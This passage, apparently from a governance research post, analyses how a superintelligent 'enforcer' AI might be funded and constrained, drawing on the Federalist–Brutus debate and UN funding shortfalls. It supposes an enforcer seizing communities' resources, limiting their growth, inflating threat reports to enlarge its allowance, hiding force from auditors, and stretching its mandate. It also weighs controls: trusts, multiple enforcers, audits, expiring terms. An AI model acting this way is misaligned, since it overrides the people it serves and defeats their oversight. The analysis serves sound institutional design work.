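| A ruler whose power is at risk | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Doesn't build it |
| An enforcer with its own energy | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Forbids it |
| An enforcer that counts the community's gain in full | 4 | 0 | 2 | +2 | Allows it |

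An enforcer with its own energy supply loses the reason Olson gives for rulers to want prosperous communities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly predicts that if AI systems come to produce much of the tax revenue, a state will depend less on its citizens and have less reason to invest in their skills. The paper compares such a state to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue. In Robinson's model, natural resources also give rulers more reason to neglect development, because the resources make power more valuable without making roads more useful.

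An independent supply also has an advantage, because the enforcer wouldn't have to collect tribute, which caused many of the revolts against Athens. Its resource needs would give it no reason to exploit the communities or to help them, so how it treated them would depend on its goals. The same is true to some extent of governments in oil states. Oman spent much of its oil money on public services, while Equatorial Guinea, with a comparable resource income per person, left most of its people very poor.

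Trade might give the enforcer another reason to leave the communities their land. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky notes that the stronger side may still gain more by taking the other's land. Trade alone wouldn't protect a community if the enforcer could produce more with its sunlight than the community could.

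### Caring about the communities directly

In the last row of the table, the enforcer values the railway because the community benefits from it. The enforcer would allow the railway as long as it gave that benefit more than half the weight the community does. Unlike a tax incentive, this concern doesn't depend on the enforcer's revenue, and it wouldn't fade if machines did all the work or the enforcer were about to retire.

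But an AI's concern for people is harder to check than a tax rate. The founders would have to trust that training had produced this concern and that it would last. The enforcer would also have to care about the right thing. If it valued prosperity for its own sake, it might push railways on a community that had chosen to live without machines.

An enforcer that cared about everything in people's lives would also have a reason to interfere in all of it. A narrower concern, for the losses that its own acts and prohibitions cause, would suit its job better. It could measure those losses by what each community wants and leave everything else to the communities. This would give it a reason not to seize energy, refuse a harmless AI system or put a base in C. It wouldn't stop the enforcer from overruling a community when it thought the danger was great enough, and it would do little to correct a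 mistaken reading of the mandate.

### When conflict is likely

Conflict over growth seems more likely than conflict over energy. An enforcer can get energy from places where nobody lives, but to stay stronger than its communities, it must either outgrow them or limit them. It would be most tempted to limit them when its lead is small, a few communities are growing much faster than the rest, and it gains nothing from what they build. All of these conditions could easily hold in the first years after its launch.

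Disputes over the enforcer's rules could arise at any time. They become much more dangerous if the enforcer alone decides what threatens its ability to work, because it can then treat any shortage as a reason to use force.

Athens had reasons to take silver, ships and mines from its allies. An enforcer with its own supply of resources could do without such things. It would have little reason to fight the communities if it also had a wide lead over them, an independent judge of its mandate and even a modest concern for the harm it did them. But that lead would leave them unable to resist if the enforcer turned out to lack that concern.

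## Who could supply the enforcer without giving it a stake against the communities?

Americans argued over much the same problem in 1787 and 1788, while the thirteen states decided whether to adopt a new constitution. The Articles of Confederation, then in force, made Congress responsible for the common defence but let it raise money only by asking the states. The new constitution would let Congress tax people directly.

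Alexander Hamilton defended the change in *The Federalist 23* (1787). He wrote that the powers to raise armies, build fleets and pay for them "ought to exist without limitation", because nobody can foresee every danger or the means needed to meet it. Anyone who wanted to limit those means, he argued, would first have to show that the dangers were limited. In *The Federalist 30* he added that a nation's needs are usually at least equal to its resources.

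An enforcer could make almost the same argument, because its task never ends, nobody knows what weapons it will face, and its needs grow with the communities' strength. Hamilton was recommending what people should give a government, while Omohundro and Bostrom were predicting what an agent would try to get. But an enforcer that reasoned like Hamilton would consider any cap its founders put on its resources a mistake, and it might look for ways around it.

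"Brutus", an opponent of the constitution whose identity is still uncertain, wrote the most careful reply. In *Brutus 6* (1787) he agreed that means should fit ends, but pointed out that defence was only one of the ends. The states also had courts to run and debts to pay. If people couldn't afford both federal and state taxes, the states would have to give way, and would soon be raising money only with Congress's permission. He feared that Congress's power to tax would "swallow up" the states. Limiting Congress to taxes for the common defence and general welfare wouldn't help, because Congress would decide what those words covered. An enforcer that interpreted its own mandate could expand its claim on resources in the same way.

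*Brutus 7* (1788) concedes that nobody can foresee every danger, but argues that a country can estimate the force it needs against its probable enemies. Most of America's were an ocean away. Brutus would have given Congress a defined source of income, such as a tax on imports, which would grow with trade and population. In an extraordinary attack, the country would have to rely on the special efforts of its people.

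The states adopted the constitution, and both men turned out to be partly right. Import duties supplied most federal revenue until the Civil War, as Brutus had hoped, but Congress needed other taxes during the War of 1812 and the Civil War. The national government now collects more tax than all the states together, yet the states survived, partly because their own voters elect Congress. The communities would not have that protection, since none of them would elect the enforcer. Brutus's plan has a different weakness when applied to an enforcer, because the enforcer's most likely opponents are among the communities that supply it.

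Hamilton added that if people couldn't safely trust a government with the powers its job required, they should reject it rather than set it up and deny it those powers. Forethought takes a similar view of its own proposal.

### What happens when members don't pay

Hamilton expected an underfunded government either to plunder its people or to waste away. He wrote that the Ottoman sultan, for example, had no right to impose new taxes, so the sultan let provincial governors rob the population and then squeezed the money out of the governors.

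The American Congress was growing weaker for lack of money. By the end of June 1786, the states had paid about $3.5 million of the nearly $12 million it had requested since September 1782, or 29%. In the last two and a half years of that period, the coin that reached the treasury exceeded the cost of the civil government by only about $39,000, and Congress also owed interest on its war debts. It had asked for an import duty of its own in February 1781, but the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree. According to the notes to *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (1783), the request failed in December 1782. A second attempt also failed.

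*Coercive Powers Amendment* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) explains that Congress could either tax people directly or force the states to pay. But forcing the states would have required an army, and the states weren't paying for one.

Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, used a simple economic model to show why rational states wouldn't share the costs as the Articles intended. For example, if every dollar of dues buys three dollars' worth of safety, spread evenly among ten equal communities, the community that pays the dollar gets back only 30 cents' worth. Each community therefore does better by not paying, even though all would be better off if everyone paid. Non-payment also spreads. Dougherty (2009), in *The History of State Compliance*, quotes Oliver Ellsworth, a delegate to the constitutional convention, who said that some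 states had paid at first and stopped when they saw others paying nothing.

The United Nations has a similar problem today. Its peacekeeping budget for 2025–26 was $5.38 billion, less than 0.5% of the world's military spending (UN News, 2025), and members didn't pay it in full. In October 2025, officials announced that they would send home about a quarter of the troops and police in nine operations (Reuters, *UN to slash a quarter of peacekeepers globally over lack of funds*, 2025).

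The UN ended that year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to 1News' *UN faces imminent financial collapse without urgent action, chief says* (2026). In May 2026, its top management official warned that cash for the regular budget would last only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN had borrowed from its reserves and from closed war-crimes tribunals to get through the previous autumn. Hamilton had predicted that a government in this position would divert funds meant for other purposes.

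The United States accounts for most of the shortfall. It paid $827 million in September 2026 but still owed more than $4 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that unpaid peacekeeping dues from all members had reached $4.1 billion by October. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto.

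Success can also make people less willing to pay. Colin Stewart, who led the UN force in Cyprus, told UN News that people ask why peaceful places still need peacekeepers, when the peacekeepers are the reason those places are peaceful. If an enforcer prevented every war for fifty years, communities with no memory of war would ask the same question about it.

Neither the old Congress nor the UN was strong enough to plunder its members, but a superintelligent enforcer might be. Some of today's AI models have already broken rules more often when researchers blocked the permitted way of finishing a task.

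### Five ways to pay for it

The communities could supply the enforcer in at least five ways.

| Source | Could the enforcer gain when communities lose? | Who can cut it off? | What if it isn't enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed endowment of unclaimed resources | Yes, by slowing their growth | Nobody, once it has the resources | It falls behind |
| Dues | Not directly | Any group of large payers | It shrinks or collects by force |
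| Taxes it collects itself | Yes, by taking more | Nobody | It raises the rate |
| Income from trade | Yes, by keeping out competitors | Its customers, if they can do without it | It sells more or charges more |
| An allowance tied to the strongest coalition | Yes, by exaggerating the threat | Whoever releases the allowance | It asks for a new assessment |

An endowment needn't take anything a community now owns. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 19 million times the power people use now. The founders would have to exempt the endowment from the ban on premature claims to space in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. They would also be giving away something later generations might want, and the enforcer couldn't use much of the endowment until it had built an industry in space.

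The greater difficulty is that the endowment's size is fixed. If it can support twice the force the enforcer needs today, it will be large enough until the strongest coalition doubles its capacity. After that, the enforcer can keep its lead only by holding the communities back. A larger endowment would postpone this, but the communities would spend longer under an enforcer that was far stronger than they were and that nobody could cut off.

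Dues have the opposite fault. In the earlier example, the enforcer needs 60 units of force against a coalition with 40% of the communities' capacity. If everyone pays in proportion to capacity and the coalition stops paying, the remaining dues support only 36 units, which is less than the coalition's 40. The other communities would have to pay two-thirds more to restore the full 60 units, just when they would most want to spend on their own defence. A reserve that covered five years of costs would give them time to respond, but it would also let the enforcer run for five years after everyone had lawfully decided to stop paying.

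Taxes solve this problem in the way Hamilton wanted, by letting the enforcer collect without anyone's permission. How intrusive this would be depends on the tax. Brutus pointed out that to tax cider, officials would have to license the mills and inspect what they produced. He preferred taxes that needed simple laws and few officers. An enforcer might tax cargo moving between communities, much of which it would be watching anyway. But it would then lose revenue whenever a community chose to live apart and make everything it needed, a choice the arrangement is supposed to protect. Olson argued that taxes give a ruler a stake in prosperity, but this is little reassurance because the stake is small when the tax rate is low.

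Funding the enforcer through trade would avoid forcing anyone to pay, but it could bias the enforcer's decisions about which AI systems are safe enough to run. If the enforcer sold medicine designs and a community built an AI that produced them more cheaply, the enforcer would be auditing its own competitor. It might reject the system for bad reasons without noticing that its income had affected its judgement. People can also ask Forethought's enforcer to monitor their contracts. Charging for this would create another conflict, because communities would buy more monitoring the less they trusted each other. The founders could forbid the enforcer to sell anything in a market it regulates, but that would exclude it from nearly every market, because it audits all advanced AI.

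The allowance could instead be tied to the danger by setting it at 1.5 times the strongest coalition's capacity. This would partly satisfy both Hamilton, because the total has no preset limit, and Brutus, because the rule is definite. The enforcer would also have less reason to slow the communities' growth if it could count on its allowance keeping pace.

Both the enforcer and the communities have a reason to misreport the coalition's strength. If the enforcer is allowed 1.5 times that strength and reports 40 units as 48, it receives 72 units instead of 60. The communities have a reason to hide what they can make. The allowance also has to be updated as the coalition grows. If it stayed fixed, a coalition growing at 3% a year would take almost 14 years to catch up with the enforcer. A coalition whose capacity doubled every year would catch up in seven months, so an annual review would be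 too slow.

The most promising way to supply the allowance is probably from a large store of unclaimed resources that the communities hold in trust and release according to the formula. If there were ten trustees and stopping a release took seven votes, a coalition that controlled four of them couldn't cut off the enforcer's supply, but a broad majority could. The store would also meet Hamilton's objection to relying on dues only in emergencies, which was that states that hadn't paid their regular dues were unlikely to pay extra in an emergency.

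But an enforcer strong enough to do its job could probably seize the store. The trust would remove several of the enforcer's reasons to take from the communities, but the enforcer would still be able to.

### Several enforcers that check one another

Having more than one enforcer might make a seizure harder. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a variant with an American and a Chinese enforcer, but leaves open what would happen if the American enforcer tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese enforcer tried to keep the American one from intervening.

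Two equal enforcers also have an arithmetical problem. If one fails and joins the strongest coalition, the other can't outmatch both of them, however much force each enforcer has. With more enforcers, the loyal ones can combine. If *n* enforcers have *x* units each and the coalition has 40, the loyal ones keep a margin of 1.5 to 1 when

(*n* − 1)*x* = 1.5 × (40 + *x*).

The table gives the force this takes, and the chance of failures if each enforcer has an independent 1% chance of failing.

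| Enforcers | Force each needs | Total force | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that at least two fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No amount is enough | – | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 9.6% | 0.43% |

Ten enforcers would need only a third more force than the 60 units a single enforcer needs, and could survive one failure. But two failures would be more likely among ten enforcers than among five. The table also assumes that the loyal enforcers act together immediately and that failures are independent. For failures to be independent, the enforcers would need ten different designs, each requiring a separate effort to make an AI safe.

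The founders could instead divide one enforcer into separate systems for deciding, checking and acting. This works only if the system with the weapons physically can't use them without codes from the other two. An attacker could then stop the enforcer from responding by disabling any one of the three. Even without an attack, if each system were down for nine hours a year at different times, the enforcer would be down for 27 hours.

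### Sites and audits

Keeping the enforcer off the communities' land would avoid disputes like those over the bases at Guantánamo and Akrotiri. Its computers could be on the Moon, since a signal takes only 1.3 seconds to reach Earth. Its interceptors would have to be closer, because at 10 kilometres a second they would need nearly 11 hours to arrive from the Moon. They could be kept in low orbit, but each would pass over a given place only briefly. If each were in range 5% of the time, the enforcer would need at least 20 to keep that place covered.

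Some bases would therefore probably have to be on community land. A lease with an end date and a list of permitted uses would be better than giving the enforcer sovereignty over the land, provided a court independent of the enforcer could apply the lease. But a host that could close a base at any time might do so just before its allies attacked. A notice period long enough to build a replacement would prevent that, though the host would have to wait to close the base.

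Sites outside everyone's territory are also harder for communities to inspect. Regular audits could partly make up for this. An auditor far less intelligent than the enforcer could still measure the power going into a computing centre, the heat coming out and the number of machines inside. The auditor would learn how much power and hardware the enforcer was using, but not what it was computing, so audits are better suited to enforcing a cap on resources than to finding out what the enforcer intends.

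If the enforcer has 60 units and the auditors can measure them only to within 5%, it could hide 3 units. In the earlier example, that was all the force an enforcer needed if surveillance kept the communities nearly unarmed. The auditors would also learn where the sensors and interceptors were, which would help a community plan an attack. The communities could publish the totals and keep the locations secret, but most of them would then have to trust the auditors.

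### Terms that lapse unless renewed

Americans partly settled the dispute between Hamilton and Brutus with a time limit. Congress may raise armies of any size, but under the Constitution it can't fund them for more than two years at a time. Congress can stop paying for an army without first proving that it has become dangerous.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends explicit expiry dates for any major new institution that governs superintelligence. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date might also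 make governments more willing to accept an enforcer, since a government could agree to terms for ten years that it would reject if they were permanent.

The prospect of an enforcer's office lapsing would give communities a reason to arm well before the renewal date, whereas a lapse in Intelsat's agreements might have made telephone calls more expensive. Even with a 95% chance of renewal at each ten-year vote, the office would have a 40% chance of lapsing within a century. Requiring consensus would raise that risk by letting each major power demand concessions for its vote, much as any one state could block Congress's import duty.

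What happens when a vote fails therefore matters a lot. For decades, the UN had to credit members with unspent money even if they had never paid it, which made its cash shortage worse. According to Camelli's *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* (2026), the General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026, but only for a four-year trial. If the members can't agree on what comes next, the old rule could return.

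The founders of an enforcer could choose a safer default, in which the office continues without a vote but any increase in its allowance expires unless the communities renew it. If an increase expired, the enforcer would return to its previous allowance and keep its existing duties. The communities might have a decade or more to agree on new terms before the strongest coalition caught up with the enforcer if their economies grew by a few per cent a year. They would have only months if their capacity doubled every year, and some of them might then prefer to let the talks fail.
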